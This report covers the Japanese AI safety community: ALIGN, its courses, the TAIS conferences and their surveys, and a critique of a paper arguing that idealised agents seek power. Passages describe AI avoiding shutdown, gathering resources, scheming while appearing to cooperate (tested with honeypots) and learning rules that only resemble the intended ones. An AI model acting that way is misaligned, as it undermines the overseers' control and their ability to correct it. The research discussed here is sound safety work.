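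*ALIGN Webinar #12 with Jesse Hoogland* covered singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe pioneered. The theory uses geometry to study how well a model fits its data as its internal settings change. Hoogland and other alignment researchers abroad use it to look for distinct phases in a language model's training, which ALIGN compared to the solid, liquid and gas states of matter. Hayashi also works on the theory.

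### Study groups and a scenario contest

ALIGN also ran study groups on interpretability, AI governance and "guaranteed safe AI", the approach behind Dalrymple's programme. Members could continue these discussions on ALIGN's Slack, mainly in Japanese. Kadoi valued the Slack as a place where researchers from different fields discussed alignment from many angles, including existential risk. Takahashi counted about 100 active members in June 2024. Hayashi counted more than 290 members a year later but did not say how many were active, so activity may not have tripled. It is unclear whether the workspace was connected to the Slack channel that came out of JAC 2023.

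ALIGN held a "Superintelligence Future Scenario Contest" with JSAI, Japan's AI society. The format suited Takahashi, who had published a paper on scenarios in 2018. Entrants in such a contest imagine a particular future in detail without having to accept that a catastrophe is likely, so the contest could have reached researchers who find the usual arguments for existential risk unpersuasive. There is no public record of the entries or winners, so it is impossible to tell whether it did.

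### What has been translated?

Conjecture named neither the texts that JAC 2023 participants had started translating nor the translators. There is no public catalogue of these translations, and nobody has reported whether the translators finished them or still update them. People were evidently still translating in 2026, when Koskinen listed translation among the activities of various small groups with about 25 part-time volunteers between them, but Koskinen didn't name any texts either. Japanese readers have no obvious place to find out what is available.

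In a LessWrong discussion, *Why don't we proceed with the discussion in Japanese and English*, the Tokyo lawyer who had the hunch about abstract arguments added that machine translation was making the choice of language less relevant. Kadoi's own contribution is some evidence for this view. He does not speak fluent English but took part using the translation program DeepL, and he invited foreigners to read ALIGN's Japanese articles the same way.

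But Kadoi was already interested enough to make the effort. A busy official who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to look for an English essay and put it through DeepL. According to Koskinen, many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn about AI risk but don't have enough material in Japanese. Machine translation also doesn't solve the vocabulary problem that troubled guests at JAC 2023. ALIGN's Japanese name spells out the English word "alignment" instead of translating it, which is consistent but explains nothing to a newcomer. Texts written for Japanese readers may therefore be more useful than translations, especially for people outside research.

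### Courses in Japanese

Takahashi announced that ALIGN would launch an introductory course on alignment on 10 July 2024, the "first ever in Japanese". Maruyama had told Kidd in June that the course would be AI Safety Fundamentals, from the British organisation BlueDot Impact. Both were describing plans, and ALIGN does not seem to have published how many people enrolled in or completed the course.

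It was not quite the first, since by early 2024 Masayuki Nagai of Effective Altruism Japan was hosting an online study group in Japanese called Alignment 101/201. Rogers, who mentions Nagai as a member of AI Safety Tokyo, was glad that someone else was reaching Japanese speakers. Takahashi's claim is true if a study group does not count as a course, but the difference between the two is small because AI Safety Fundamentals also depends on group discussion.

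A third person, Hori (2023), turned the course's opening sessions into Japanese slides, *技術面から見るAIセーフティ(AI Safety Fundamentals Alignment Course)*, and posted them that December. The slides explain how a machine learns from examples, then cover the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Hori's example is an AI whose goal is to cure cancer. It needs resources for its research and cannot cure cancer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to gather resources and avoid being stopped. Hori's reading list is entirely in English, which shows how little else a beginner could find in Japanese.

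Within about a year, Nagai, Hori and ALIGN each set out to teach the basics of alignment in Japanese. Hori does not mention the other two, and there is no sign that the three shared materials. Volunteers with little spare time would probably have done better to write one good set of materials and teach from it together, though some duplication is harmless because each discussion group needs a leader.

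### The writer bioshok

The most persistent writer on the subject in Japanese may be someone who goes by bioshok. On LessWrong, bioshok describes regularly posting in Japanese about alignment and the long-term risks of AGI. Rogers credits bioshok with talks in Japanese at SIG-AGI, JSAI's special interest group on AGI, and at other events. A participant under nearly the same name asked Kidd how seriously the field took the possibility of AGI by 2027. In 2026, bioshok joined the council of ALIGN's new chapter.

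On 30 January 2024, bioshok3 (2024) completed a long Japanese guide to the serious risks of AI and their history, *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景*. It begins with how fast AI is improving and how far alignment and governance lag behind. It then covers existential risk, when AGI might arrive, and how quickly AI might then become superhuman. The guide uses the Center for AI Safety's four categories of catastrophic risk, which are malicious use, competition between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. It thus also introduced Japanese readers to a framework that many people abroad were using.

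The guide's summary argues fairly cautiously that if people fail early on to control advanced AI, they may lose the ability to correct their mistakes later. bioshok stresses that experts disagree about whether this could happen soon. But solving the technical and political problems could take decades, so it is reasonable to start now, even if advanced AI is decades away and a catastrophe is not very likely.

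This is a good argument for some preparation, though it does not establish how much. It also resembles the kind of argument that the lawyer on LessWrong expected to fail in Japan. If he is right, the guide mainly serves readers who were already curious. Readers' reactions would be useful evidence, but nobody seems to have collected them.

### ARENA comes to Tokyo

Kidd suggested running ARENA in Japan, and this has partly happened. ARENA teaches engineers the practical skills of alignment research, such as building language models and examining how they work inside. TARA, a training programme for the Asia-Pacific region, teaches the ARENA curriculum in Saturday sessions over 14 weeks, and Tokyo is one of its six cities in 2026. The schedule suits Tokyo because many people interested in safety there have full-time jobs they can't easily leave.

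Koskinen reports that TARA Tokyo has three part-time teaching assistants and enough money for about half of one full-time post. He names two other problems: few people have heard of the programme, and there are too few English-speaking student groups. The second problem suggests that the programme is taught in English, whereas Kidd had recommended a Japanese version. Teaching in English may not be a problem for people who read research papers in English, but it would exclude good engineers who can't.

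Finding work afterwards is also a problem. Koskinen knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan from overseas, did independent safety research for around six months and left the field when they could not get funding. Some had completed ARENA, TARA or a similar programme. He has spoken to about a third of the country's safety community, so he guesses the true number is two to four times higher. His guess depends on people he hasn't met leaving as often as those he has, but even a dozen is a lot for such a small field.

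### ALIGN in 2026

According to Koskinen, ALIGN holds monthly panel talks and tries to raise awareness among researchers on almost no budget, and its board would like to do more but lacks the money. He does not mention the introductory course, and he credits other volunteers with leading BlueDot discussion groups in Japan. A separate organisation, AGI Hub, tries to reach the general public and has $1,250 a month for its one employee. Teaching and outreach in Japanese therefore extend well beyond ALIGN, but Koskinen calls the community fragmented, partly because its members' skill in English and Japanese varies widely.

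## The Technical AI Safety conferences

AI Safety Tokyo's largest project was the first Technical AI Safety conference, a free event on 5 and 6 April 2024 in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay. It organised the conference with Noeon Research, an AI start-up, in collaboration with ALIGN, the AI Industry Foundation and the software company Reaktor Japan. In a report that July, AI Safety Tokyo listed four goals:

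- to show Japanese researchers who were new to the field how people do technical safety research
- to let established safety researchers share ideas
- to earn AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research a good international reputation
- to make TAIS a "Schelling conference" for technical safety, meaning one that people attend because they expect everyone else in the field to be there

The organisers wrote that they had "certainly" achieved the first three and that the fourth remained to be seen.

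In his announcement, Blaine Rogers also argued for holding the event in Tokyo, writing that people outside Japan often overlook the country's specialists in singular learning theory, collective behaviour, artificial life and consciousness. Visitors were therefore supposed to learn from their hosts as well as teach them. JAC 2023 had promised the same exchange but mostly failed to deliver it.

### Noeon Research

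Noeon Research is trying to build a generally capable AI system without training an ever larger language model. On a job board for software developers, it describes itself as a 30-person team headquartered in Tokyo and calls its design "graph-neuro-symbolic". Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols and rules.

Noeon's design centres on a graph of linked concepts, each with a type that limits how it can combine with others. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the system turns the description into a formal account of the things involved and their relations. It then translates this account into input for a solver, a program that searches for an answer satisfying a set of constraints. Language models can learn to read and change the graph. The company says people can inspect, audit and reverse every step.

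Noeon also argues that the design is safer because people can read the system's reasoning steps. This gives them a better chance of catching a mistake or a harmful plan than they would have with a language model, whose internal activity is very hard to interpret. The weak point is probably the first step. If the system misunderstands the user's description, the solver will give a checkable answer to the wrong problem. A graph can also grow too large for anyone to read. The company's profile gives no test results, so it is hard to say how well the design works or whether it would stay readable in a much more capable system.

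Noeon shared several people with AI Safety Tokyo. The group's members page lists Rogers as the company's research communications officer, Kaitlan Melone as its operations and talent acquisition liaison, and Andrei Krutikov as its chief executive. Krutikov may be listed only as an honoured guest.

Noeon stood to benefit from the conference. The organisers included the company's reputation among their stated goals. Recruiting was also part of Melone's job, and a free event for people who can do technical research is a good place to find staff. Noeon wants to build general AI, which is in some tension with hosting a conference on its dangers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in the same position and both sent speakers.

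Because of the overlap, the conference depended on a few people with the same employer, and could easily move if they did. The overlap does not show that Noeon controlled the programme. Most of the 2024 talks were about neural networks or the theory of agents, and a company that wanted to advertise its own architecture would have chosen different subjects. The overlap also does not make AI Safety Tokyo a company project, since Rogers paid for the group's first year himself.

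### How the organisers chose the talks

The organisers invited most of the speakers and found the rest through an open call for papers and extended abstracts, which closed on 31 January 2024. They particularly wanted submissions from people in artificial life who would not otherwise have thought of a safety conference. Noeon offered to pay for travel and accommodation for anyone whose presentation was accepted.

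The organisers received 25 submissions and judged 19 of them relevant. They offered talks for five of these and posters for the other 14. Only seven posters appeared, two of them without their authors. The organisers did not explain why half of the poster presenters dropped out. There were 18 talks in total, so about 13 must have been by invitation.

This screening was light, and the conference was "non-archival", meaning it published no proceedings and authors could publish the same work elsewhere. This is sensible for a new event because researchers can present unfinished work without losing the chance to publish it in a journal. The drawback is that readers cannot judge the conference's quality from a volume of papers, though the organisers put recordings of the talks online.

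### The 2024 programme

The talks covered six research agendas. The organisers treated developmental interpretability as a branch of mechanistic interpretability, and causal incentives and artificial life as branches of agent foundations.

- **Mechanistic interpretability** is the detailed study of how a particular neural network computes its output.
- **Developmental interpretability** is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training, using singular learning theory.
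- **Scalable oversight** is the attempt to keep AI systems under human supervision as they become more capable. In one version, a person supervises a weak AI, which helps to supervise a stronger one, and so on up a chain.
- **Agent foundations** is theoretical work on what an agent is and how to design one that is provably safe. A typical problem is how to build an AI that has no reason to resist being switched off.
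- **Causal incentives** research uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system would gain by influencing, given what it was trained to do.
- **Artificial life** research includes the study of how goal-directed behaviour can emerge from simple parts.

The speakers included Hoagy Cunningham of Anthropic, Noah Siegel of DeepMind, Scott Emmons of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and James Fox of the London Initiative for Safe AI. Dan Hendrycks, Ryan Kidd and Jesse Hoogland, who all gave ALIGN webinars that year, also spoke. So did Stan van Wingerden, Hoogland's colleague at Timaeus, which has produced much of the work on developmental interpretability.

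Only one of the nine speakers named in the organisers' report, Manuel Baltieri of Araya, worked for a Japanese organisation. The two researchers named as representing singular learning theory were foreign, even though the theory originated in Japan. The other ten speakers may have included more people from Japan, since organisers tend to name guests foreign readers will recognise. But on this evidence, ideas probably travelled mostly into Japan.

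Two posters shared the best poster prize. Fazl Barez presented one of them, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. He and his co-authors identified the neurons in a language model that responded most strongly to a chosen concept and deleted them. When they retrained the model, it quickly recovered its performance, and the concept reappeared in earlier layers of the network and in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts.

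This matters for safety because one way to make a model less dangerous is to remove what it knows about dangerous subjects, such as making weapons. Barez's result suggests that the model may regain that knowledge if somebody trains it further. But the team worked with small models, and deleting neurons is only one way to remove knowledge, so the result does not prove that all such methods fail.

The other winner was Alex Spies's *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. Spies and his colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to solve mazes presented only as text. The researchers could reconstruct the whole maze from a network's internal activity at a single point in the text, with only a simple linear calculation. They also found components that connected each square to its neighbours.

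The networks had evidently formed something like a map. A maze is a useful test because the researchers know exactly what a correct map looks like and can check their reading of the network against it. Nobody has such a reference for a large language model's picture of the world, so it is much harder to know whether the same tools work there.

The organisers had room for 150 people, and 105 attended in person, including the speakers. About 400 people watched the live streams, but never more than 18 at once. Even if 18 people had watched throughout 14 hours of streaming over the two days, the average viewer would have seen less than 40 minutes.

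### What the survey found

Sixty-eight of the 105 in-person attendees answered a survey afterwards, a response rate of 65%. The organisers give the rate as 58%, which would imply about 117 people, so they may have used a different total, perhaps one that included people who registered but did not attend.

A second error, in the opposite direction, overstates the speakers' satisfaction. Fifteen of the 19 speakers responded, and 13 said that the conference had been worth both their preparation and whatever else they could have done with the time. The organisers sensibly considered the worst case, in which all four missing speakers thought it a waste of time, and claimed that "at least 70%" would still have been satisfied. The correct figure is 68% (13 out of 19), a trivial difference.

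This was an improvement on JAC 2023, where the people who already knew the subject got the least out of the weekend. With that conference in mind when they wrote the survey, the organisers expected the more prestigious speakers to gain less, but they found no such trend. One caution is that the speakers spent little on their trips. A respondent who might not find the money to come in 2025 wrote that they would definitely return as a speaker if the organisers again paid for travel and accommodation.

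Newcomers made up 26 of the 68 respondents. They reported no more trouble understanding the talks than people who worked for safety organisations or had published safety research. They were the most likely to be highly satisfied, but also the only ones to give a neutral answer. The categories are loose. Three self-described newcomers worked for a safety organisation, and half of the respondents who worked for one did not consider themselves part of the safety community. Only 13 respondents had published safety research, fewer than the number of speakers who answered, so at least two speakers must have come from neighbouring fields, as the organisers had hoped.

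About 31 respondents (45%) said they had met a new research collaborator. If none of the attendees who didn't respond had met one, the figure for the whole conference would be about 29%. The organisers had hoped for more. Speakers were slightly more likely than others to report a new collaborator. People with a high h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written, were much less likely to report one. Senior researchers may have had enough collaborators already.

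A person who ticks this box soon after a conference has met someone they would like to work with, but many such plans come to nothing. The organisers wrote that it was too early to tell whether the collaborations would lead to important research. In its 2025 funding update, AI Safety Tokyo said the conferences had connected institutions such as RIKEN and the University of Tokyo with others such as Anthropic and Oxford, but it named no paper or project. It does not seem to have followed up with the 31 people. Some of them may well have written papers together without telling the organisers, and a short email to each would be an easy way to find out.

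The conference was in English. The organisers considered simultaneous interpreting into Japanese but found it too expensive. In the survey, 80% of respondents said they spoke technical English, around 45% spoke at least conversational Japanese, and 20% were native Japanese speakers. People with weaker English found the talks harder to follow but were about as satisfied as everyone else. The organisers thought those who struggled with the talks had probably enjoyed meeting people.

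These numbers cast doubt on the claim that the conference certainly achieved its first goal. Only about 14 of the 68 respondents were native speakers of Japanese, and the number who were also new to the field was probably lower, though the organisers did not publish it. Most of the native speakers may also have been among the fifth of respondents who lacked technical English. If so, the lectures worked least well for the researchers the organisers most wanted to reach.

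The organisers suggested that few Japanese speakers came either because the event was in English or because foreigners in Japan, though only about 2% of the population, are so much more interested in AI safety that they outnumbered the locals. The survey cannot show which explanation is right because it covered only those who came. Some attendees with weak English were satisfied, but this is poor evidence that language was no barrier, since the people it bothered most would have stayed at home.

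The organisers translated their website and press releases into Japanese and wrote directly to many universities and media outlets, but this was evidently not enough. The quality of the translation, which volunteers from Effective Altruism Japan provided, may have been a small part of the problem. *TAIS 2024*, AI Safety 東京's bilingual event page, translates "emergent behavior" with the word for an emergency and "singular learning theory" with a word that means "solo", so a Japanese specialist in either field would have had to guess that the conference was about their subject.

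When asked what they wanted more of the following year, 60% of respondents chose structured networking, 40% chose unstructured networking and 30% chose lectures. Most said they would come again. The organisers concluded that almost everyone would return if the event were convenient enough, but this is optimistic because about a third of the attendees had not answered. Some of those who hesitated mentioned jet lag or difficulty funding the trip.

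### TAIS 2025

The second conference took place on Saturday 12 April 2025 at Tokyo Midtown, an office and shopping complex. It was much shorter than the first, lasting from noon until 5 p.m. According to AI Safety Tokyo's event page, it consisted of a brief opening talk and two workshops of an hour and 45 minutes each, compared with 18 talks the previous year.

Ryota Kanai led the first workshop, on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working separately and that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to all of them at once. Kanai's title connected the theory to conscious AI and to direct links between brains. Adam Gleave, of the American research organisation FAR.AI, led the second workshop, on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and how to secure it.

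The pairing came closer to the exchange that Rogers had promised in 2024. One workshop covered a subject in which Japan has a research tradition, the other covered mainstream safety research from abroad, and each got equal time. The organisers also set aside 45 minutes for lunch and networking and three hours for an evening party. This met the demand for more conversation, although most of that time was unstructured, which fewer people had asked for.

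The call for papers was broader than the first, keeping the technical subjects and adding AI governance and "artificial consciousness and posthuman ethics", including whether people owe anything to machines. The organisers also asked for position papers on subjects that were not prominent in Japan, or on obstacles that kept good researchers from doing useful work. They would consider anything else if its authors could argue convincingly that it advanced AI safety in the country.

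Authors could submit up to eight pages to TAIS 2025. The editors judged each submission's originality, technical strength and relevance themselves, without outside reviewers. They could reject it, accept it as a poster or, rarely, ask its authors to lead a workshop. They encouraged people to send work that might be irrelevant, because they liked reading research that was hard to classify. A poster was therefore stronger evidence that the editors found the work interesting than that it was correct. This is normal for a workshop, and peer review would have been a lot of work for volunteers.

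The organisers published neither a list of the posters nor a head count. The event page on Luma, a ticketing website, showed 203 people "Going" before the conference and "169 Went" afterwards. There were only 120 seats, so the figure of 169 most likely counts everyone who registered and did not cancel. Some people who register for a free event usually don't turn up, so attendance may have been close to the previous year's 105. The page for the evening party, Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Networking Party*, showed 49 people going, although there was room for 80.

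Matthew Farr, one of the presenters, kept a public record of what he got out of the trip. In *Urgent top up funding to present poster at the Tokyo AI Safety*, he explained that a travel grant of up to $1,500 had come through too late to cover any reasonable flight. He asked for another $700 for the flight and five days in Tokyo. His poster would have been displayed without him, but he thought it would be more effective if he was there to explain it.

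Afterwards he reported that he had made about five new contacts he had since been in touch with, strengthened about three existing ones, and had four valuable conversations about his research. He was glad he had gone, but he did not think the trip had been very productive for sharing his work more widely, and he had connected less with the Tokyo safety scene than he wanted.

Farr is only one person, but his disappointment is more credible because he had just told a funder what he hoped to achieve, which gave him some reason to make the trip sound successful. A visitor with up to five days in the city could still leave without getting to know the local community well, which suggests that a single afternoon was too short to introduce people properly. His report is also more useful than the 2024 satisfaction scores because he counted contacts that had lasted beyond the event.

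### The move to Oxford

In its 2025 update, AI Safety Tokyo credited the two conferences with giving Japan "a consistent venue" for AI safety research. It was looking for sponsors and partners for a third, which took place on 14 May 2026 in the Examination Schools in Oxford.

*Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, as partners. It does not list AI Safety Tokyo. MATS was the sponsor, and a local student group provided volunteers. The event was again free, but it lasted a whole day and had room for 300 people, including staff and speakers. The organisers have not published attendance figures.

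The programme mixed technical and political subjects:

- Fazl Barez, who had shared the poster prize in 2024, opened the day with a talk on what it means to understand something in the age of AGI.
- Viktoriya Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who had visited Tokyo in 2017, spoke about tests for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Her tests use "honeypots", realistic situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave.
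- Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of large language models, argued that such models are not the way to alignment.
- Sara Bernardini and Alessio Lomuscio covered autonomous systems that take account of risk and methods for verifying that a machine-learning system behaves reliably.
- Markus Anderljung spoke on regulating frontier AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the prospects for cooperation between China and the West.
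- Oliver Sourbut asked whether safety engineering could help people to model the risk of losing control of AI.

Rogers, listed as an employee of Noeon, moderated one of the two panels, on AI safety. The panellists were his chief executive, Krutikov, along with Marcus, Krakovna and Barez. This was a more visible role for Noeon than it had in the published accounts of the Tokyo conferences. Marcus is a longtime advocate of neuro-symbolic AI, the approach Noeon is pursuing. He is famous enough that any organiser might have invited him, and Krakovna and Barez both study neural networks, so the panel was hardly an advertisement for the company. Still, the 2026 programme gives more reason than the 2024 one to ask whether Noeon's interests affected it.

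The event had little remaining connection to Japan. None of the eight main speakers worked for a Japanese organisation, and the second panel covered AI governance in the United States, China and the European Union. People in Japan could follow most of the programme online, but the first talk began at 6:30 p.m. Tokyo time and the closing session ended after 2 a.m.

Koskinen writes that TAIS moved to Oxford because it was good enough for Noeon to pitch there and Tokyo "didn't have the funded ecosystem to keep it". This explanation supports his appeal for funds, but it is plausible, since the group had said that a 2026 conference would depend on finding sponsors and partners. The Oxford organizers do not seem to have publicly given their own reasons for the move.

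Money is probably not the whole explanation. Rogers had lived in Britain since late 2024, which made a conference in Oxford much easier for him to organise. Noeon also has a British company, Noeon Research UK Ltd, which handled the registrations in 2026. Japan Dev's *Noeon Research*, a profile on another job board, gives London as the company's global headquarters in its data table, although its text says Tokyo. Four of the eight speakers worked at Oxford, Cambridge or Imperial College London, so they needed no long flights or hotels.

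A richer group in Tokyo might have kept the conference by paying someone to replace Rogers as organiser. In this sense Koskinen is probably right that funding made the difference. But a grant for the venue and flights alone might not have been enough, because both hosts of the 2025 conference worked for Noeon and the volunteers who stayed behind had full-time jobs.

The move looks like a success for the conference itself. The conference had twice as many places as in 2024, a university partner, and a location that many more safety researchers could reach by train. These changes bring it closer to being the Schelling conference its founders wanted. The move did much less for the goal of showing Japanese researchers how to do safety research. The 2026 event page does not mention a conference in 2027, and AI Safety Tokyo would need new partners or sponsors to hold a conference of its own.

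## ALIGN's mathematical research

ALIGN's own research is mostly theoretical. Takahashi showed a four-part map of alignment work in June 2024. He called work on single AI models "micro" alignment and work on whole societies "macro" alignment, and divided each into work on current AI and work on future AI. Testing a chatbot for harmful answers is micro work on current AI. Macro work draws on subjects such as artificial life, the social sciences and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good collective outcome. Takahashi put a question mark after mechanism design.

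He then placed five ALIGN projects on the map. Judging by their subjects, a paper by Hayashi and others on what happens inside transformers is micro work on current AI, and three projects concern future AI and society: Takahashi's own scenarios from 2018, Yamakawa's proposal for research on life after superintelligence, and Hayashi and Yamakawa's planned analysis of whether a society with superintelligence could be stable. Kanai and Fujisawa's preprint on a universal theory of consciousness is harder to place.

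The following February, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) took up the control of a single, highly capable future system, which none of the five had directly addressed. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an ideally intelligent agent would seek power partly because of how it learns, even if nobody gave it a goal that called for power.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

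The argument starts from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts at about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program at about one in a million. As observations arrive, AIXI discards or downgrades the programs that predicted them badly. It then calculates how much reward each course of action would earn in each remaining world and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

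AIXI is the best possible agent by the Legg-Hutter definition of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable worlds and gives simpler worlds more weight. No computer can run AIXI, because nobody can compute the weighted mixture of worlds exactly.

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI in 2023. AIXI plans by examining every possible sequence of future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions. It makes this forecast using a weighted mixture, ζ, of policies (rules for choosing actions), with more weight on those that have predicted its past behaviour well. At each step it picks the action that would bring the most reward if it then behaved as forecast. Under suitable conditions, its performance approaches AIXI's over time.

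Self-AIXI avoids the search through future actions but still relies on AIXI's uncomputable mixture of worlds, and Hayashi and Takahashi assume unlimited computing power and memory. A summary on LessWrong, *Universal AI maximizes variational empowerment new insights*, overstates the improvement by presenting Self-AIXI as a practical agent that needs drastically less computation.

### Measuring control in bits

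Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what happens to it. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and its later states, over all the ways the agent could choose its actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action (or sequence of actions), S′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. The mutual information between A and S′ is the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other.

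An agent in a room with five doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room, can produce five distinct outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With two such doors, it would be 1 bit. With ten doors that all led to the same place, it would be 0 bits, because the choice would make no difference. A switched-off agent also has 0 bits, which is why people who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown are interested in the concept.

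Exact empowerment is hard to calculate in a complicated world, so researchers use a lower bound. They introduce a guesser, q, that sees the final state and assigns a probability to each action that might have led there. For any guesser,

I(A; S′) ≥ average of log₂ [ q(a | s′) / p(a) ]

The right-hand side is the variational empowerment. If the agent picks among the five doors at random and the guesser always gives the true door a probability of one half, the bound is log₂ (0.5 / 0.2), or about 1.3 bits. A perfect guesser raises the bound to the true value, about 2.3 bits. The shortfall equals the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the correct probabilities and the guesser's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they match.

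### From empowerment to power-seeking

Hayashi and Takahashi work with a version of Self-AIXI that scores each action as follows:

score(a) = Q(a) − λ ln [ π\*(a) / ζ(a) ]

Q(a) is the reward the agent expects if it takes action a and then behaves as forecast. π\* is the optimal policy, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The logarithm, averaged over the optimal policy's actions, is the KL divergence between π\* and ζ. The argument has three steps. As the agent learns, its forecast of itself approaches the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. The divergence has the same form as the shortfall in the empowerment bound, so shrinking it raises variational empowerment. An agent that maximises empowerment is power-seeking, because it tries to keep its options open and its influence large.

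The second step falls well short of supporting the third. When the shortfall disappears, the bound equals the true mutual information, but that value may still be small. In the room with two doors, a guesser that starts at chance and becomes perfect raises variational empowerment from 0 bits to 1 bit. The agent has gained no control, and the calculation gives it no reason to move to the room with five doors. To show power-seeking, Hayashi and Takahashi would need to show that the agent prefers situations with higher true mutual information.

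It is also unclear whether the extra term is part of standard Self-AIXI. The paper's abstract describes it as one of Self-AIXI's "established terms", but the appendix presents it as a proposed addition to the standard rule and calls the version without it conventional. An agent could calculate the term only if it already knew the optimal policy. The term also vanishes once the agent has learned that policy, so it cannot explain any power-seeking that remains afterwards.

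A smaller problem is that the appendix gives λ as positive in one place and negative in another. Suppose the optimal policy takes an action 90% of the time and the agent forecasts 50%. With λ = 1, the rule lowers that action's score by 0.59 and raises the score of the only alternative by 1.61, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. A negative λ has the effect the appendix describes, so this is probably a slip that the pair could easily correct.

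Hayashi and Takahashi also cite the older argument that power is useful for almost any goal, so a reward-maximising agent still has a reason to seek it whatever the status of the extra term. They want to add a separate, intrinsic reason by connecting Self-AIXI to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to reach states it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. Their example is an AI scientist whose only goal is to discover the truth. According to the LessWrong summary, it might try to secure more laboratory equipment and computing power.

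This is a good example because people might well consider such a system harmless. But the AI scientist seeks the equipment to learn more, so power is still a means to its goal. The example shows that curiosity can be a dangerous goal, but not that the agent values control for its own sake.

### The dilemma of AGI development

Hayashi (2025), in *20250529_AGI開発のジレンマ*, argued at JSAI's annual conference that an agent can't reach AIXI without maximising empowerment, so anyone who wants AGI has to keep increasing AI systems' autonomy. More autonomous systems tend not to follow their users' instructions, so developers face a dilemma between capability and obedience.

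This doesn't follow from the paper, though many people in AI safety would accept something like it on other grounds. According to the paper's appendix, the standard Self-AIXI already converges to optimal behaviour without the added term. Even if any agent that converges will close the gap in the bound along the way, the rise in variational empowerment is then a by-product of learning, and developers do not have to add it. AGI is also not AIXI, since a system could do most human intellectual work while falling far short of perfection in every computable world.

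Having many options is also different from ignoring instructions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a 2025 paper by Precup, Richens and colleagues at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, defines a companion measure, plasticity, as how much an agent's observations can influence it. An obedient system needs plasticity because people's instructions have to change what it does. A capable assistant might have a lot of both empowerment and plasticity. Hayashi's dilemma would be more convincing if he showed that raising an agent's empowerment reduces its users' influence over it.

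### Would it hold for a language model?

Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual and state three idealised assumptions: the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, with a probability above zero; the agent has unlimited computing power and memory; and it can approximate empowerment tractably. The convergence argument in the appendix also requires that the policies the agent considers include the optimal one.

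A language model satisfies few of these assumptions. Its developers first train it to predict text by adjusting a finite set of numbers, then train it further with examples, ratings or rewards. It does not weigh every computable world, and nothing guarantees that its training ends at an optimal policy. Two models with equally good training scores could behave quite differently in a situation that was not in their training, whereas in the theory learning always ends with the same kind of agent. Training with rewards brings a model somewhat closer to the agents in the paper, so the theory is a reasonable source of hypotheses. Testing them would require experiments, which the paper does not include. One such experiment would give a trained agent a choice between equally rewarding situations with different numbers of options.

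Hayashi posted the nine-page preprint on 20 February 2025 and a revised version on 3 March, and listed no journal or conference for it. Yamakawa and David Dalrymple, who both have ties to ALIGN, gave feedback, but this is not the same as anonymous peer review. The LessWrong summary drew one short comment, from a reader who liked the direction of the work and hoped to see the mathematics applied to groups. The paper most needs a specialist in AIXI to check the step from the KL term to power-seeking.

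### Finding when a transformer learns

ALIGN's interpretability project was closer to present-day AI. It aimed to show when a transformer learns structure in its training data, and what that structure is. The method came from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory.

Neural networks violate the assumption in classical statistics that different settings of a model's parameters give different models, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both multiply the input by six, so no amount of data could tell them apart. Large networks have many such redundancies, and the classical theorems do not apply to them.

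Watanabe's theory replaces the number of parameters with a learning coefficient, which measures a model's effective complexity. In a June 2025 talk, Hayashi explained it with an image of rising water. The model's error forms a landscape over all its possible settings, with the best settings at the bottom of a valley. As water fills the valley to a small height ε above the bottom, the volume of settings under water grows in proportion to a power of ε, leaving aside a logarithmic correction. The exponent is the learning coefficient.

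If a model has one parameter w and an error of w², the values of w with error below ε span a width of 2√ε, so the learning coefficient, which is the exponent of ε, is ½. If the error is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and the coefficient is ¼. A classical model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2, but a neural network's can be much lower because many of its parameter settings produce the same behavior.

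The coefficient matters because it appears in the formula for free energy, which determines the solutions that a Bayesian learner prefers:

free energy ≈ n × loss + coefficient × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, and lower free energy is better. A simple solution might have a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and a complex one a loss of 0.08 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has a free energy of about 135 and the complex one about 425, so the learner favors the simple solution even though it is less accurate. With 100,000 examples, the figures are about 10,058 and 8,576, so the learner favors the complex one. The switch happens at roughly 22,500 examples.

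Such a switch is a phase transition, like water freezing. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, stresses the same preference for simpler, less accurate solutions. It argues that most alignment techniques work by changing the distribution of training data, which affects a model's internal structure only indirectly. If so, a developer who trains a model to behave well might get a simpler rule that only resembles the intended one. If researchers could see when new structure forms, they could better decide when to look inside the model.

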